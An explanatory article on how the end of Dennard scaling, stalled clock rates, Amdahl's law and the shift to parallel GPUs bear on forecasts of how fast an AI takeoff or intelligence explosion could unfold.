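# Physical limits of computing hardware and the speed of an AI takeoff

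## Why does the speed of an AI takeoff depend on hardware?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long that would take. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), an early economic model of the process, treats a takeoff of a month as fast and one of 50 years as slow. A short takeoff would leave little time for clear warning signs to appear or for the technology to spread beyond whoever built it first. Hardware matters to this dispute because AI systems are programs. Anyone who has a program can copy it in minutes, but each copy needs chips to run on, and people have to design, manufacture and power those chips.

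The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, since designing machines is intellectual work, and that machine could design a better one still. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for years of advances arriving in months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it more strictly, for the mathematical case in which capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI that keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. AI already does part of the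 work of improving AI. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that AI did 1% of the company's research and development work on its own in March 2026, with people supervising only in broad terms, and 26% by August.

Davidson's preferred measure of takeoff speed depends on hardware. It is the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. This period begins before AI reaches human-level ability and ends around the time it does. Automating a task requires enough chips to do the work as well as an AI with the ability to do it. An AI that can do half of all tasks has automated almost nothing if the available chips can run only one copy of it. Davidson also separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in effects on the world, which regulation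 could delay for decades after the capabilities existed.

### Chips, operations and effective compute

A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch, and a chip is a piece of silicon carrying billions of them, wired into circuits that do arithmetic and store the results. A clock signal keeps the switches in step. Each tick is a clock cycle, and a modern processor goes through a few billion every second. A core is a unit within a processor that works through its own stream of instructions. An ordinary central processor, or CPU, has at most a few hundred cores. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, was first designed to draw 3D scenes, but GPUs now do most of the world's AI computation. According to the programming guide of NVIDIA, the leading GPU designer, a CPU runs a few tens of instruction streams as fast as possible, while a GPU runs thousands at once, each more slowly, and gets much more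 done in total.

That total is usually a number of FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 1.5 × 2.25, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). NVIDIA rates it at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and about four times that on less precise 8-bit numbers. A 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 of these chips and reaches 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. A computation of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy the whole site for 72 days if every chip ran at its peak rate throughout.

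Numbers this large are easier to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand, and six are a factor of a million. Going from one Rubin chip to 40,000 is an increase of between four and five orders of magnitude.

AI companies use their chips mainly to train models and to run them. During training, the chips process huge amounts of text and other data in batches, adjusting the model's internal numbers slightly after each batch to reduce its errors. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can now take three months or more. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses those numbers without changing them to answer a question one token (a short piece of text) at a time. A company trains a model once and may then run many copies of it. It also needs chips for experiments that test new training methods, and the computing power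 it uses for them is called research compute. A chip can't do one of these jobs while it is doing another.

Better software gets more ability out of the same chips. Researchers express this as effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In an example from the funder Coefficient Giving's summary of Davidson's report, one FLOP of training with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software. A company that also used ten times as much physical computation would have a hundred times the effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small one from 2025. Both took the same amount of computation to train, yet the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. The article's best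 estimate is that software now multiplies effective compute about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

These totals don't measure how quickly a single line of work gets done. Throughput is all the work a system does per second, across everything it runs in parallel. Serial speed is how fast it completes a chain of steps when each step needs the result of the one before. A thousand examiners can mark a thousand exam scripts in the time one examiner takes to mark one, but they would be no faster than one person at a calculation whose thousand steps each depend on the previous answer.

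Estimates of a future AI workforce are estimates of throughput. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million because the number of tokens per day of work is uncertain. They assume that AI systems with expert-level research ability would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. Their estimate does not cover how long one of these researchers would need for a problem that can't be divided into parts.

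### The three feedback loops

"AI improving AI" covers several processes that run on very different timetables. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates them into three loops.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data used to build the next AI. The only physical requirements are the chips a company already has and the electricity to run them. The main delay is training the next model, though adjusting a finished model takes less time.

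In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor firms such as NVIDIA, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuit patterns onto silicon, so that each new chip does more. AI could do the thinking inside a data centre, but the experiments need laboratories, and a better design has no effect until a factory produces it in quantity. Existing factories can often start on a new chip layout straight away, but a new kind of printing machine takes longer because engineers first have to build it and fit it into a factory.

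In the chip production loop, AI and robots would increase the number of chips by taking over the building and running of chip factories, and the mining and transport that supply them. This loop needs land, raw materials, machinery and energy. It also needs robots far more capable than those of 2025, when Forethought described robotics as a relatively slow area of AI.

| Loop | What improves | Delay in each round | Estimated room to grow |
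|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and data | About 3 months to train a new model | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Performance of each chip | Many months to refit factories and print chips | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Number of chips | Years to build factories | 5 orders of magnitude, using energy captured on Earth |

The last column gives Forethought's estimates of how far each loop could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits. They are all very rough, especially the software estimate of twelve orders of magnitude. It starts from a guess that the first AI to match top human experts will need 10²⁹ FLOP of training, compared with about 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. That difference accounts for five of the twelve orders of magnitude. The other seven are a guess at how far learning could improve on the human brain.

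If the table is roughly right, the loop with the most room for improvement also has the shortest delay. This is why most arguments for a very fast takeoff are about software, and why they depend on whether the software loop can run for long without the other two.

### Where hardware enters the argument

One dispute is about how fast a single AI can think. More chips allow more copies of a model to run, but they speed up any one chain of reasoning much less, and processor clock speeds largely stopped rising in the mid-2000s. Chan and colleagues, who take a fast explosion seriously, accept that their growth equations break down at the extreme, in part because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

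Another disagreement is over how much better chips can get. Forethought's estimate of a millionfold improvement assumes that engineers come close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy a computer must release as heat to erase one bit of information. In the same analysis, Forethought estimates that the present way of making chips allows only about a hundredfold improvement, which would support a very different takeoff.

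The speed of a takeoff also depends on how fast more chips can be made. A chip factory takes years to build, and AI would have to shorten that time considerably before new factories could contribute to a takeoff lasting months. But if new software could make far better use of the chips already in use, those chips would amount to a hardware overhang, and the early part of a takeoff could happen without any construction.

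Finally, the importance of new chip factories depends heavily on whether software research would stall with a fixed supply of chips. If AI researchers can keep finding better algorithms with the chips they have, a takeoff could be well advanced before the first new factory opens. But if each new idea needs a larger experiment than the last, the supply of chips limits how fast software can improve.

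The evidence is divided on whether AI progress would sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% and rising. Karthik Tadepalli, in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), simulated AI progress with computing power and human labour held constant, and got an intelligence explosion in 49% of runs.

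### A ceiling and a rate

People often confuse two claims about hardware limits: that physics or engineering puts a ceiling on how capable AI can become, and that something restricts how quickly AI can approach that ceiling, wherever it is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) distinguishes them on a graph of ability against time, where a ceiling is a horizontal line that the curve cannot cross and a limit on the rate stops the curve from becoming too steep. The Landauer limit is a ceiling because it would hold however long engineers worked on the problem, whereas the time it takes to build a factory restricts only the rate.

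According to the summary of Davidson's report, the length of a takeoff is roughly the distance to cover divided by the average speed. Suppose that in one world the ceiling on effective compute is twelve orders of magnitude away and effective compute doubles every year. A factor of a trillion is about 40 doublings, so reaching the ceiling takes about 40 years. In a second world, the ceiling is only three orders of magnitude away, but effective compute doubles every month. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so reaching the ceiling takes about ten months. The first world needs about ten years to match the second world's final level, though it eventually reaches a level a billion times higher. The second world has the more sudden takeoff despite its lower ceiling, so knowing the height of the ceiling isn't enough to predict how sudden a takeoff will be.

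A limit on how fast hardware can improve can also lengthen a takeoff, even if the ceiling on total improvement stays the same. Ord retells a 1985 thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling of computer speed takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the total never passes four years however many doublings there are. If the ceiling is a millionfold improvement, or 20 doublings, they reach it just before the four years are up. If no doubling can take less than three months, because new chips take time to make, the 20 doublings take seven years and nine months. With a minimum of one year per doubling, they take 21 years.

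Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is likely. He calls the time one trip around a feedback loop takes its generation time. Generation times currently range from seconds, for changes to the software tools around a model, to decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI better at research, so they would probably run out of improvements early unless the slower loops also produced some.

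Forethought's scenarios combine different ceilings and rates of progress. In the "bumpy" scenario, a software explosion quickly yields about three orders of magnitude of progress and then slows, with further progress limited by chips. The "gradual" scenario has no software explosion. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, held back by chipmaking delays, but the ceiling is high enough that effective compute eventually doubles every few months or faster. In the "rapid" scenario, software alone yields six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens chipmaking delays before the software gains run out.

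A ceiling affects the rate of growth in one way. If the ceiling is low, accelerating growth may reach it before getting up to speed. Forethought estimates that the theoretical top speed is around a hundred times the recent pace, with effective compute doubling every day or so. A software loop with room for a thousandfold improvement would have ten doublings to reach that speed.

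## Why did processors stop getting faster in the mid-2000s?

For decades, anyone who wanted a program to run faster could wait for the next generation of processors. Each generation had a higher clock rate, so it finished every step of a program sooner, including steps that depended on the result of the one before. According to the trade publication eWeek, Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 gigahertz (GHz), or 1.5 billion cycles per second, in 2000, and its first dual-core Pentium ran at 3.2 GHz in 2005. The fastest desktop processors sold in 2026 reach about 6 GHz in short bursts, and the GPUs in AI data centres run at roughly 2 GHz. Clock rates stopped climbing because the voltage inside chips stopped falling. At a fixed voltage, each faster generation would have produced more heat than an ordinary computer could get rid of.

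### Dennard scaling

A processor's basic circuits are small groups of transistors, each producing a 1 or a 0. A circuit signals a 1 by filling its output wire with electric charge, and a 0 by emptying it. Capacitance, C, is the amount of charge that the wire and everything attached to it hold for each volt. If the supply voltage is V, filling and emptying the output once turns CV² of energy into heat. Kogge (2011), in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, traces half of that loss to the filling and half to the emptying. A circuit that does this f times a second gives off heat at a rate of

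power = C × V² × f

Voltage counts twice here, so cutting it by 30% saves more power than cutting capacitance or frequency by 30%.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what would happen if voltage shrank along with the transistor. Their rule, known as Dennard scaling, divides the voltage and every dimension of the transistor, including the thickness of its insulating layer, by the same number. That number is typically 1.4 from one generation of chips to the next. The silicon also needs a higher concentration of the impurities that make it conduct.

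Each transistor then covers about half its old area, since 1.4² is about 2, so twice as many fit on a chip. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The area halves and the thickness falls to 0.7 of its old value, so capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its old value. Voltage falls by the same factor, so each switch uses 0.7 × 0.7², or about a third, of the energy it used before.

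The circuit also switches faster. The charge it has to move, C × V, has halved, while the current moving that charge has fallen only to 0.7 of its previous value. Switching therefore takes 0.7 times as long, and the frequency can rise by 40%. At that frequency, the circuit uses a third of the energy per switch but switches 1.4 times as often, so its power falls by about half. Twice as many circuits now fit in the same area, so power per unit area stays the same.

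This stops working if the voltage stays put. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value one generation earlier.

| | Voltage falls, frequency rises | Voltage fixed, frequency rises | Voltage and frequency fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Capacitance per circuit | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Energy per switch | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
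| Power per circuit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

Five generations of scaling as in the middle column would multiply power per unit area by 32. Holding the frequency constant would reduce that factor to a little over five, which is still a lot of extra heat to remove. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) works through the same case with a fixed power budget. If the circuits speed up without a drop in voltage, the new chip can run only half its area at once. It does 1.4 times the work of its predecessor, compared with 2.8 times under Dennard scaling.

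Dennard and colleagues tested their rule on two sets of transistors, one with an insulator five times thinner than the other. When they plotted the smaller transistor's voltage and current at a fifth of the scale, its curves closely matched the larger one's. But the small current that flows while a transistor is turned off did not shrink as the rule required, and they wrote that designers of chips for room temperature would have to accept this.

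### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, passes a level called the threshold voltage. Below that level, an energy barrier holds back most electrons. But electrons at any given temperature have a range of energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier. These electrons form a leakage current, which produces heat even when the circuit is idle.

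A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold, so designers who lower the supply have to lower the threshold too or accept a slower chip. Leakage grows exponentially as the threshold drops because of the spread in electron energies, which depends on temperature and doesn't narrow when transistors shrink. According to the National Research Council, leakage rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, where leakage was too small to matter. Lowering one by 500 millivolts, to 300, multiplies the leakage by about 100,000.

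For years leakage used almost no power, because a tiny leak can grow a thousandfold and still be tiny. In *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, Borkar (1999), who ran Intel's circuit research laboratory, expected the leakage current from a given width of transistor to grow fivefold each generation. The total width of transistors on a chip was also growing by half each generation, so the chip's leakage current would grow 7.5-fold. Because the voltage was falling, leakage power would rise by less, about fivefold. At that rate, leakage power that starts at 1% of switching power overtakes it in three generations.

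Manufacturers name chip generations after a length that once matched the size of the smallest features. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, found that supply voltage had fallen in proportion to this length, at about 10 volts per micrometre, from 5 volts at 0.5 micrometres to about 1.3 volts at 0.13 micrometres (130 nanometres). After that, it fell slowly or not at all. If the trend had continued, a 32-nanometre chip would have run on 0.32 volts. Fuller and Hill (2011), in *The Future of Computing Performance*, put the lowest workable threshold voltage at 0.2 to 0.3 volts and say the supply voltage must be at least three times the threshold, so they estimate that it cannot go below 0.8 or 0.9 volts. Kogge reproduces industry projections from 2013 that were slightly lower, at 0.7 volts for 2024.

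Designers could have cut leakage by raising the threshold voltage again, but they would then have needed a higher supply voltage to recover the lost speed, and the energy of each switch grows with the square of the supply voltage. Horowitz and colleagues put the best compromise at the point where leakage is about 30% of switching power, although the exact figure makes little difference. Designers therefore accept heavy leakage in fast chips, because a less leaky chip of the same speed would use more power overall.

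Refrigeration would help, since colder electrons have a narrower spread of energies. The National Research Council's committee thought that the cost of refrigeration would usually far outweigh the gains, especially in homes and offices, but that it might be worthwhile in large computing centres.

The insulator under the gate was also nearing its minimum thickness, since Dennard scaling requires a thinner one each generation. Kogge describes insulators only about four atomic layers thick, and at that thickness electrons tunnel through. According to *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, a 2026 post on the blog The Shape of Code, manufacturers redesigned the gate in 2007 around materials such as hafnium oxide. A layer of hafnium oxide gives the gate as much control over the transistor as a much thinner layer of the old material. This let transistors keep shrinking, but it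 didn't change the energies of the electrons, so the limit on the threshold remained.

### From forecasts of 10 GHz to two cores

Rapid gains in processor speed during the 1990s had made bold forecasts seem safe. In 1989 Intel predicted that a processor in 2000 would run at over 250 megahertz, and the Pentium 4 ran at six times that speed. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001), then Intel's architecture chief, reported that clock frequency had risen 50-fold in a decade. He attributed a factor of about 13 to better manufacturing and a factor of 4 to better design.

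This was far more than Dennard scaling could explain. Features had shrunk from 1.0 to 0.18 micrometres, so Dennard scaling alone would have raised frequency less than sixfold. Designers got much of the rest by splitting each instruction into more and shorter stages, which left less work to finish in each clock cycle. According to the National Research Council, a clock cycle at the end of the 1980s lasted 60 to 90 times as long as a simple circuit took to switch. In 2003–2004 it lasted only 12 to 25 times as long, and there was little left to gain from shortening it further. The extra speed also produced more heat. Horowitz and colleagues found that power per unit area rose 30-fold, even though voltages had been falling roughly as Dennard scaling required.

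Intel's engineers foresaw this problem. Borkar pointed out in 1999 that processors already used more power per unit area than the heating coil of a kitchen hot plate. If the trends continued, a processor in 2010 would use about 2,000 watts, or 10,000 watts if voltages stopped falling. The National Research Council puts the practical limit for air cooling at about 130 watts. Outside Intel, Butts and Sohi forecast in *A Static Power Model for Architects* that leakage would reach half of a chip's total power within three generations.

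Gelsinger gave the most famous of these warnings in February 2001. According to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001), he warned that chips on their current path would match a nuclear reactor for heat by about 2010 and the sun's surface five years later. Yet in his conference paper, Gelsinger predicted a processor of 20 to 30 GHz for 2010. He wrote that "business as usual" could not continue and recommended putting several processors on one chip, but in addition to raising clock rates.

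Later Intel forecasts were lower, though still far too high. At a developers' conference in 2001, Paul Otellini, then an Intel executive, demonstrated a 3.5 GHz Pentium 4 and said the company was convinced it could take the design to 10 GHz. That year, according to eWeek, IBM introduced the Power4, the first processor with two cores on a single piece of silicon. It ran at 1 GHz.

By October 2003 the Pentium 4 had reached 3.2 GHz and used about 75 watts. Borkar (2003) showed leakage approaching half of total power in *Challenges and Opportunities in Continuing Moore's Law*, and argued that once it reached half, lowering the voltage further would make no sense. Borkar's recommendations included larger on-chip memories, specialised circuits and several smaller processors on each chip.

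Seven months later, on May 7, Burt (2004) reported in *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon* that Intel was cancelling Tejas, which was to be the next Pentium 4, and a related server chip called Jayhawk. Intel also brought its dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. The New York Times, quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004), wrote that Intel had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall".

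At first, an Intel spokesman told IT World Canada that engineering and manufacturing difficulties had nothing to do with the decision to cancel Tejas, and that dual-core chips made more business sense. In CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*, Otellini, by then Intel's president, attributes the company's "right-hand turn" to heat. He says Intel would otherwise have hit a "power wall", and that nobody can ship a desktop processor that uses 150 watts. The two explanations are compatible if Intel could have manufactured Tejas but saw no way to keep making its successors faster. From then on, all of Intel's new processors would have more than one core.

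Intel's first dual-core Pentium went on sale in April 2005 at 3.2 GHz, a clock speed the single-core Pentium 4 had reached 18 months earlier. Two cores could do more work than one, but only for software that could divide its tasks between them.

### What stopped and what continued

Accounts of when Dennard scaling ended differ by several years, partly because its parts failed at different times. Horowitz and colleagues say that voltage began falling more slowly at the 130-nanometre generation, and one generation earlier for the fastest processors. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013) says that Dennard scaling stopped at 90 nanometres, the next generation. Kogge dates the end of rising clock rates to 2004, while The Shape of Code dates it to 2007. The order of events matters more than the exact year. Voltage stalled first, chips ran hotter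 for a few years, and clock rates stalled once the chips were as hot as cheap cooling allowed.

Kogge estimates that voltage continued to fall after 2004, but by only about 7% per generation, down from about 21% before. Dennard scaling requires a 30% drop per generation.

Transistor counts kept rising. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is separate from Dennard scaling, though people often use its name for both. The Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million transistors. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 336 billion, spread over more than one piece of silicon. That is 8,000 times as many, or 13 doublings in 26 years. Over the same period, the top clock rate of desktop processors doubled only twice, the first time by about 2003.

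If clock rates had kept rising by 40% every two years, processors would have gone from 3.2 GHz in 2003 to about 150 GHz in 2026. The end of this trend matters for arguments about takeoff that treat "faster computers" as a single quantity. Solomonoff's thought experiment, in which AI researchers speed up along with their computers, dates from 1985, when better chips did shorten each step of a program. Since the mid-2000s, better hardware has mostly allowed more steps to run at the same time, which raises throughput far more than serial speed.

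### How far ahead engineers saw it coming

The basic physics was in print 30 years before Intel cancelled Tejas. The 1974 paper discusses leakage, mainly as a concern for memory chips, but does not predict that it would halt the fall in voltage, although Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues write that the original theory did not consider leakage at all. Five years before the cancellation, Borkar published estimates of how large the problem would become. Intel's executives were still promising 10 GHz two years later.

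They may have been confident partly because the industry had escaped a similar problem before. In the 1980s, chips built with an older kind of transistor circuit, nMOS, were getting too hot, so manufacturers switched to CMOS, which nearly all chips still use. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that a CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar nMOS one. Even in 2005, *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)*, a keynote at the Hot Chips conference for chip designers, described power challenges as "neither new nor fundamental". It quoted Gordon Moore, for whom Moore's law is named, asking in 1965 whether anyone could remove the heat from a chip with tens of thousands of components.

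The comparison with the 1980s is imperfect because manufacturers then already had a working alternative in CMOS, which dates from 1963. Fuller and Hill note that nothing comparably mature was available when CMOS reached its own limit. Several candidates used new materials but still controlled current with an energy barrier, so they would leak for the same reason. The National Research Council cites a study in which the best of these only about doubled performance at the same power. Its committee expected any fundamentally different device to take at least a decade to reach mass production.

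Forecasts became much more accurate once the industry accepted the limit. Its 2009 roadmap projected that the clock rates of the fastest processors would no more than double each decade. The 2013 projections were 5.3 GHz for 2020 and 6.2 GHz for 2024, close to what the fastest desktop chips reached.

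## What did the shift to parallel chips recover, and what was lost?

The shift to parallel chips restored growth in throughput but not in serial speed. Some programs can barely be split among cores, so their users lost the regular speedups that new processors used to bring.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the indivisible part of a program limits what extra processors can do for it. If p is the divisible share of the program's original running time and n is the number of processors, then

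speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If a program runs for 100 minutes on one core and 95 of those minutes are perfectly divisible work, then p = 0.95. On 8 cores, the 95 minutes shrink to about 12 and the other 5 don't change, so the program finishes in about 17 minutes, or 5.9 times as fast. On 100 cores, the divisible work takes less than a minute and the whole program takes just under six, a speedup of 16.8. That is less than three times the speed on 8 cores, from 12.5 times as many cores. With unlimited cores the program would still take 5 minutes, so the speedup can never exceed 20.

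Real programs vary widely in how much they gain from extra cores. Thompson's *Moore's Law goes Multicore* reports speedups for Stata, a statistics package whose makers rewrote it for multicore chips. On eight cores, the median Stata command ran 2.7 times as fast as on one. Logistic regression, which breaks into nearly independent calculations, ran 6.5 times as fast. ARIMA, a method for analysing time series, ran only 1.2 times as fast because its calculations depend on one another. By Amdahl's formula, these speedups imply that about 97% of the work in logistic regression can be divided among cores, compared with 72% for the median command and 19% for ARIMA.

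The same restriction applies inside a single core, which can work on several instructions at once. The lecture slides *How to get peak FLOPS (CPU)* explain that each operation takes a certain number of clock cycles, so a chain of dependent operations takes at least the sum of those delays. Running several chains side by side raises throughput but doesn't make any one chain finish sooner.

In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson gave a more hopeful calculation, based on the observation that people who get a bigger computer often take on a bigger problem. Suppose the 5 indivisible minutes stay the same, but each of 100 cores now gets 95 minutes of work. The job takes 100 minutes, and a single core would have needed 9,505, so the speedup is about 95. Amdahl's calculation applies to someone who wants a particular answer sooner, and Gustafson's to someone who wants to do more in the same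 time, but in both cases the job takes at least 5 minutes.

### Which firms benefited

While clock rates were still rising, few firms rewrote their software for parallel machines. An Intel employee told Thompson that a firm would have done so only if it wanted the speed too badly to wait a few years to get it automatically. Once clock rates stalled, annual improvement on a standard set of processor benchmarks fell from 52% to about 20%. The film studio DreamWorks had been doubling the computing power behind each new *Shrek* film. In 2008 it began an expensive rewrite of its animation code and got a 70% improvement.

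Thompson used the switch to parallel chips to estimate what faster computing is worth to a business. Thompson combined the accounts of Swedish firms from 2001 to 2007 with a market-research survey of the software used at 6,600 of their workplaces. Thompson also sent about 300 computer scientists a questionnaire on which kinds of software could use several cores, and roughly a fifth replied. The respondents rated accounting and antivirus programs as more parallel than web browsers, for example. Thompson then scored each workplace by averaging the ratings of the kinds of software it used.

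Thompson measured total factor productivity, a firm's output relative to its combined inputs of labour, capital and materials. He compared each firm's productivity growth before the switch with its growth in 2005–2007, and checked whether growth had increased more at firms with more parallel software. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between firms, such as better management.

After the switch to parallel chips, productivity grew about 0.75 percentage points a year faster at firms whose software was one standard deviation more parallel. The estimate was 0.62 points when Thompson used only the ranking of software types instead of their exact scores. A placebo test that treated 2002 as the year of the switch found no effect. The gap also remained after controlling for what was happening in each industry each year.

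This can be cause and effect only if firms didn't choose their software with multicore chips in mind. Intel's engineers had published warnings about heat since 1999, but a business buying a database in 2002 would have heard Intel promising 10 GHz. Intel didn't release its first tools for writing parallel programs until 2007–2009. The switch probably surprised the firms in the study, even if chip designers expected it.

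The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The study is a preliminary draft, and Thompson did not know how heavily each firm used each program. The computer scientists rated the software as it was when they answered, because they couldn't rate it as it had been in 2004. By 2007, firms whose software was one standard deviation more parallel were 1.5% more productive, which is a large difference when firms were spending only about 4% of their revenue on information technology. The gap also opened in 2005, the year dual-core Pentiums went on sale, although firms usually take several years to replace their computers. MIT's later summary, *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), reports without giving a number that firms with unsuitable software gained much less from later improvements in chips.

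### The dark silicon forecast

Even firms with highly parallel software needed chipmakers to keep adding cores, and each new core needed power. Without Dennard scaling, a chip with more cores might overheat unless part of it stayed switched off. Engineers call the unpowered part dark silicon.

*Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) forecast how much of each chip would have to stay powered off and how much speed multicore designs could still add. It combined models of transistors, individual cores and whole chips running real programs.

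The study used two sets of transistor projections over five generations, from 45 nanometres to 8. In the industry's official roadmap, frequency rose by 31% and power fell by 35% per generation. In a more conservative set, based on work by Borkar, frequency rose by 6% and power fell by 23%.

To find the least power and area that a core of a given speed needed, they collected data on 152 processors and fitted curves to the best 45-nanometre designs. On the power curve, doubling a core's benchmark score from 20 to 40 roughly triples its power.

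The third model estimated how fast a chip built from such cores would run twelve programs from PARSEC, a collection of parallel software for jobs such as compressing video and pricing financial options. Between 75% and 99.99% of the work in each program could be divided among cores. The model included the time cores spend waiting for memory. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried CPU-like and GPU-like chips, some with identical cores and others with one large core for the work that couldn't be divided. They added cores to each design until more cores stopped helping or the cores reached a limit of 125 watts or 111 square millimetres, the same power and area as the cores in a four-core Intel chip from 2008.

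On the industry's roadmap, the best designs were projected to average a 7.9-fold speedup by 2024, or about 16% a year, compared with 32-fold if performance had doubled every generation. The conservative projections gave only a 3.7-fold speedup. On the roadmap, 21% of the chip would be dark (powered off) at 22 nanometres, and more than half at 8 nanometres. GPU-like chips had the lowest average speedup, at 2.7-fold.

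A chip would have needed both more power and more parallel software to get anywhere near a 32-fold gain. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues raised the power budget to as much as 500 watts, eight of the twelve programs still gained no more than tenfold, because they couldn't keep more cores busy. When the researchers kept the original budget but let 99% of every program run in parallel, most programs gained only about 15-fold.

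### What happened to CPUs and GPUs

The roadmap was too optimistic about transistors, as Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had suspected. It implied that a 3.06 GHz core from 2008 would run at 11.78 GHz when remade at 8 nanometres, about twice the clock speed of the fastest desktop processors in 2026. The researchers' pessimism was justified for ordinary programs on general-purpose processors, whose cores were getting only a few percent faster each year by the late 2010s.

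The dark share is harder to check because designers found ways to spread power across the chip. A modern processor slows its clock when all its cores are busy and raises it when only a few are working, so much of the chip runs below full speed rather than staying dark.

GPUs did far better than the forecast. NVIDIA's Fermi chips of 2010 had up to 512 cores and could do about 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, using roughly 250 watts. The Rubin GPU is rated at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, more than 2,500 times as high. An AI data centre needs about 2,500 watts for each Rubin, including cooling and other equipment, so work per joule has risen about 250-fold. These figures overstate the improvement for any particular program, because they are peak rates and the newer operations are less precise, but those differences can't explain the whole gap between 250 and 2.7.

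Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave part of the explanation in their 2011 paper. They noted that their model recommended far fewer cores than Fermi already had, because they had fixed the power budget while real GPUs used more power each generation, and because they had chosen general-purpose programs while Fermi was for graphics. When they tried ray tracing, a method of drawing realistic images, the best 8-nanometre design had 4,864 cores and only 8% of it was dark.

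Neural networks are closer to ray tracing than to most of the PARSEC programs. Nearly all of their computation is matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third. Multiplying two tables with 4,096 rows and columns produces about 17 million results. Each result is a sum of 4,096 products and can be computed independently of the others. Researchers also kept making the networks larger, so there was always more work to divide among new chips, as in Gustafson's calculation.

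Because this work is so regular, designers could also reduce the energy used per operation. In a general-purpose core, much of the power goes to scheduling instructions, predicting which way a program will branch, and doing work that is discarded when the prediction is wrong. In a GPU, a single instruction can control many arithmetic units. Neural networks also tolerate imprecise numbers, so chips can use 8-bit multipliers, which need far fewer transistors than 32-bit ones. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a chip for running neural networks that entered service in 2015, did 65,536 8-bit multiplications per clock cycle. Google's engineers found it 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor on the company's own networks, with less than half the power. The 2011 model did not include specialised units of this kind.

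GPUs were already on sale when researchers needed them for neural networks. Programmers who could no longer count on CPUs getting faster had begun moving suitable work to GPUs, helped by CUDA, a set of programming tools that NVIDIA released in 2007. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two Fermi GPUs made for video games to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. Training took five to six days.

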